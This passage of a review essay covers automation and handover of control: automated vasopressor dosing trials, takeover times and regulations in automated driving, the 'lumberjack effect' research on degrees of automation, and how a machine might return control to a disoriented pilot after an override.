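| Abdominal surgery (Joosten, 2021) | 15 / 15 | Time more than 10% below usual pressure | Operation |
| Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, with automated fluids (Joosten, 2021) | 19 / 19 | Time more than 10% below usual pressure | Operation |
| Severe brain injury (Joosten, 2024) | 6 / 12 | Time within 5 mmHg of the goal | 4 hours |
| After heart surgery (2022) | 20 / 17 | Time below 65 mmHg | 2 hours |
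| After major abdominal surgery (2024) | 27 / 26 | Time between 80 and 90 mmHg | 2 hours |
| Septic shock (2008) | 19 / 20 | Time until the drug was no longer needed | Until then, or death |

In the five trials that measured blood pressure control, patients with a controller spent 34 percentage points more of their time in the target range and 18 points less with low pressure. The total dose of vasopressor did not differ significantly. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that patients in the septic shock trial came off the drug after a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it.

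The newest trials in the review date from 2024. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a second review from 2026, which pooled eight trials with 640 patients, many of them having caesareans. It also found better blood pressure control.

These gains look larger than the index's, but the results aren't comparable because the trials defined low pressure differently. If a patient's usual pressure is 90 mmHg, a reading of 78 counts as low in Joosten and colleagues' 2021 trials but as normal in the trials of the index. The measure also favours the controller, which only has to keep the pressure in range, while the nurse or anaesthetist has other work to do. None of these trials compared the prompt with the controller.

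### Better pressure without better recovery

The results are disappointing for recovery, which matters more to patients than their blood pressure readings. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 per cent of patients treated with the index and 7.0 per cent of those given standard care. Complications of all kinds affected 31.9 per cent of the index group and 29.7 per cent of the standard-care group. The kidney results are compatible with anything from a reduction of roughly half to an increase of roughly half. The researchers didn't collect blood pressure during the operations, so we can't tell whether the index failed to improve blood pressure or whether the improvement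 didn't help patients.

*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial, in 150 lung-surgery patients, that measured both low blood pressure and kidney injury. Treatment guided by the index reduced low pressure but not kidney injury, which affected five patients treated with the index and three treated without it.

Preventing low pressure may do less good than doctors had hoped. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes a trial in which anaesthetists aimed to keep pressure above 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, depending on the patient's predicted risk. The researchers had planned for 5,000 patients but stopped early because a benefit had become unlikely. Six months after surgery, patients' disability scores were almost the same as with routine care, and complications and deaths did not differ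 significantly.

Low blood pressure may often be a sign that a patient is already frail or bleeding, in which case raising it would not remove the cause of the harm. The treatment can also cause harm, which might cancel some of the benefit. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bauchchirurgie* (2026) reported in November that even therapy guided by how much blood the heart pumps, instead of by pressure, was apparently no better than routine care in major abdominal surgery.

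The closed-loop trials found no significant difference in complications or time in intensive care, but they were too small to rule one out. In the caesarean trial, women treated using the index had less nausea and vomiting, the clearest benefit that patients would notice.

### Why automatic dosing is easier to justify here

Even so, letting a machine adjust a vasopressor is easier to defend than letting it steer a car or push down an aircraft's nose. The controller uses one quantity, which a sensor measures continuously, and works towards a target that the anaesthetist has chosen. Unlike an icing system, it doesn't have to diagnose anything first.

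The controller also acts gradually. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 patients with no comparison group, it gave norepinephrine for a median of 95 per cent of the operation and kept systolic pressure within 10 per cent of its target for 92 per cent. The drug wears off within minutes, so the controller can correct a dose that was slightly too high. This makes F, the loss from a false action, small in the simplified rule for choosing between cueing and override. An anaesthetist who disagrees with the controller usually has time to stop the pump and take over, whereas the pilots fighting MCAS had barely any.

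These advantages depend on an accurate sensor reading. If someone lowers the operating table by 20 centimetres but leaves the pressure sensor on its stand, the reading will be about 15 mmHg too low. An anaesthetist may notice that the reading fell when the table moved, but a simple controller will raise the dose until the false reading reaches the target. MCAS had the same weakness when it relied on one faulty sensor. A separate cuff on the patient's arm would provide a check.

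A working controller can also hide a problem. If a patient is bleeding internally, the controller may hold the pressure steady for a while by giving more and more of the drug, so the anaesthetist doesn't get the warning that a falling pressure would give. The autopilot at Buffalo similarly held the aircraft's altitude while the speed fell. The display should therefore show the dose as prominently as the pressure, with an alert if the dose keeps rising. Clinicians in the trials were present and knew they were in a study, so they were probably more likely to notice a rising dose than staff who had relied on the controller for years.

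## Handing control back to the human

An anaesthetist who stops a dosing pump has usually been watching the patient all along, but a driver who takes over from an automated car may have been playing a game. In conditionally automated driving, the car steers, brakes and monitors the road, and the driver can do something else until a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving. The time budget is the time between that signal and the car reaching something it can't handle, such as a blocked lane.

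### Hands first, understanding later

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A common criterion is turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who meets this criterion has acted but may still not know what is in the next lane.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed each stage separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. Some played Tetris on a tablet, a game the researchers chose because people find it hard to put down. The table shows how long it took 90 per cent of the most distracted drivers to reach each stage.

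| Stage | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| First looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Some of these drivers were therefore in charge of the car for several seconds before they checked a mirror. Even the later times may underestimate how long drivers take to regain situation awareness, since a driver can glance at a mirror without noticing the car behind.

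Drivers take longer still to steer steadily after taking over. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, cites *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), in which drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. The car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. A slightly wandering car isn't necessarily in danger, so a time budget need not cover all of this, but a driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds is not yet driving normally.

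### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the condition with the slowest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

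The next table shows the average change in takeover time between two conditions tested in the same study. The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in seconds |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 |
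| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

A longer takeover time isn't always worse. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, while a very fast response may be a panicked swerve. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, instead of trying to make them react faster.

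Secondary tasks slow takeovers mainly by occupying the driver's hands or eyes. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, also finds slower takeovers after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road. A phone in a cradle should therefore delay takeover less than a handheld one.

The takeover signal needs a sound or a vibration, because a driver looking at a screen can miss a light. Other features of the signal's design have made little difference to how quickly drivers take over. Signals that show where the hazard is did not speed up takeovers, though they might help the driver choose the right manoeuvre. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated*, a newer review of 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 65 per cent reduction in takeover time and head-up displays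 with a 15 per cent reduction.

The two meta-analyses differ on how traffic affects takeover time. The newer one associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, while Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer with other vehicles around. The second result is more convincing about the effect of traffic itself because it compares conditions within the same studies. Across studies, heavy traffic may coincide with more urgent situations.

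Real drivers are probably slower to take over than all these averages suggest. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people are a second faster the second time. A driver who seldom has to take over will perform more like someone doing it for the first time. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the studies used real cars.

### How long should the driver get?

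In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over. Researchers have most often tested seven seconds, although some doubt that it is enough. The recommendations vary partly because researchers have different aims. One study aimed at a safe and efficient takeover and settled on ten seconds, while another asked elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds over 15.

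The review proposes a simple sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the compared studies, takeover time averages 2.65 seconds, and the buffer after the driver's first input averages 6 seconds. The buffer makes up more than two-thirds of the recommended time because the driver still has to understand the traffic and finish the manoeuvre.

Predicting takeover time from the average driver would leave slower drivers too little time. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.52 seconds to begin steering or braking in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would need more than seven seconds, and about one in 1,000 would need more than nine.

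Giving every driver a minute's notice wouldn't solve the problem either, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver and the road. A car could issue the request earlier if its cameras show that the driver's hands are full. It is harder to detect whether a driver with both hands on the wheel understands the situation.

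### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a motorway lane. The original version, in force since 2021, limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and allowed automated lane changes.

When the car reaches its limits, it must issue a takeover request and keep driving. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and, unless the car is stationary, include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may begin stopping sooner after a severe failure. The driver can take over during the stop.

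At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and another 160 metres if it then brakes to a stop at about 4 m/s². Stopping protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but it may leave the car in a motorway lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested whether ten seconds is enough time to take over. The researchers analysed data from 87 people in two simulators, who ate pretend popcorn, solved puzzles, read magazines or used phones until the car asked them to take over. Some took longer than ten seconds, but some of them may have been careful rather than slow. Nobody had told them about the limit, and they had 30 seconds and were instructed to take over when they felt ready.

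The fast takeovers are more worrying. People using phones often took over quickly without stopping what they were doing, and some drove on with the film or the game's music still playing. After the request, drivers looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. Some looked at the car's display for information. A takeover request is a command cue and may not include the reason for the takeover. The Department for Transport study suggests that displays should also explain the reason.

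The ten-second rule deals with drivers who respond too slowly, but it can't by itself stop them from taking over too soon. Regulation No. 157 partly addresses this. If a driver responds to the request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking their gaze, before it switches off. Checking gaze is a reasonable way to detect distraction, but it can't show what the driver has understood.

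A separate rule, Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Its warnings are meant to keep the driver involved throughout. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the system must prompt them to look back at the road. If they don't respond, it escalates the warnings and eventually stops the car.

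Such monitoring is necessary because people supervise automation poorly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. With partial automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, yet their mental workload did not differ significantly from ordinary driving. Partial automation therefore doesn't reliably free drivers' attention for watching the road.

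### Does more help make people worse at taking over?

A takeover request alerts the driver that the automation needs help. But automation can also fail without warning, and the operator then has to notice the failure. Performance after such a failure, or after automation hands a task back, is called return to manual.

The best-known evidence on handing control back to the human is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. They analyzed 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation, to see how performance changed with the degree of automation, both while the automation worked and after it failed.

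Because the experiments measured very different things, they converted the results to ranks. In each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again from worst to best performance. Conditions that did not differ significantly got tied ranks. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

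τ is −1 if performance falls with every increase in automation and +1 if it rises with every increase. The table gives the average τ for each outcome across the experiments that measured it.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Return to manual | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

More automation tended to help while it worked but hurt once it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

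Ranks make it possible to combine very different experiments, but they discard the size of each effect. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay both count as −1 if they are statistically significant. A large difference counts as a tie if the experiment had too few participants for it to reach significance. A designer therefore can't use the correlations to estimate how much slower an operator will be. The results for return to manual and situation awareness were only just significant in one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction.

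The meta-analysis suggests that the harm increases sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the difference between a status cue and a command cue. People who choose the action themselves may keep better track of the situation. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the reported correlation with return to manual was −.90. But judging by the individual results in the paper, only two of the six measured return to manual, one of them the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues described earlier. The correlation is therefore a weak basis for a design rule, although the boundary is plausible and fits the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports.

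### The control-room dispute

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on laboratory tasks. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a study with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room. Crews used a computerised system that helped them run test procedures, with three degrees of automation and a manual version. More automation did not make crews worse at dealing with a failed valve, and their situation awareness was better. They concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

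Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their best objection is that the valve failed while the computerised system kept working. That is like testing how well pilots manage without an autopilot by shutting down an engine and leaving the autopilot on. An aid that still works may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere.

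They also object to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators reported how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when there was more automation.

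Although Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, their objection about the valve is still sound. The control-room study is good evidence that more automation need not harm people's response to a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails. In their reply, Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces remains an open question.

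*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts.

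Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though the proportion they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. A 12-second delay may not matter to a controller with minutes to spare, but in many driving experiments it is longer than the total time drivers have to take back control.

Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their study can't show that losing it caused the delay. Students with the simpler aid also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so they may have been quicker partly because they were more willing to act. On the other hand, the automation failed one time in five, and people whose automation rarely fails might respond even more slowly.

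The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they reported feeling more tired or overloaded than usual. A system could use such reports to decide when to hand back work. But several of the relationships differed from those in an earlier study by the same group, so the reports aren't yet reliable enough for this.

### Returning control after an override

An override for disorientation needs a different handover from a takeover request. A distracted driver sees the road as it is after looking up, but a pilot with the leans may roll straight back into the turn after an override. The machine should therefore first reach a stable state, then check the pilot's awareness, and only then return control gradually.

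For an aircraft, a stable state means wings level, at a safe speed and clear of the ground. The machine should climb before offering control if it would otherwise be unable to rescue the aircraft again should the pilot immediately roll the wrong way. Thousands of test recoveries by Auto GCAS have shown that a machine can reach a safe state. But they don't show how a disoriented pilot will behave afterwards, because test pilots expect the recovery. Emergency autoland avoids the problem by continuing to fly unless the pilot chooses to take over.

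Checking that the operator understands the situation is harder. In one of the Department for Transport's simulators, drivers said "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, but a pilot with the leans (a false sense of banking) could sincerely say the same. A gaze check can also fail, because a pilot can look at the attitude indicator and still misread it.

A better check would be to let the pilot move the stick while the machine keeps flying. The Brandeis researchers recorded people's disagreements with an assistant this way to retrain it, but such recordings could also show whether someone is ready to take over. Level flight needs few corrections, so the machine might have to give the pilot a small task, such as a gentle left turn by instruments. If the pilot pushes the stick right, the machine keeps control. None of the studies described here tested such a check after an override.

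The gradual transfer could use the earlier blending formula, with the machine's weight α falling from 1 to 0 over, say, 20 seconds. Halfway through, a pilot who wrongly commands ten degrees of right bank while the machine commands level flight would get only five. The danger is that the pilot notices the weak response and pushes harder just as the stick regains its full effect. Drivers who had resisted strong steering guidance made a similar error when the guidance stopped.

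Returning control one axis at a time might be safer. The pilot could control roll while the machine holds height, then take over pitch after flying steadily for a while. People in the rotation chair crashed far more often when balancing in two axes than in one. This supports the idea, but they were learning to balance, not recovering from an override. In the air traffic experiment, people had to resolve a missed conflict entirely by themselves, and Griffiths and colleagues call for research on more gradual transitions.

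Designers of a slow handover must also allow for the machine being wrong. The 737 MAX crews could not have waited 20 seconds while faulty software assessed whether they were fit to fly. The pilot therefore needs a control, separate from the stick, that disconnects the machine at once. A disoriented pilot could use it too, and any awareness check that prevented this would also delay a pilot who is right.
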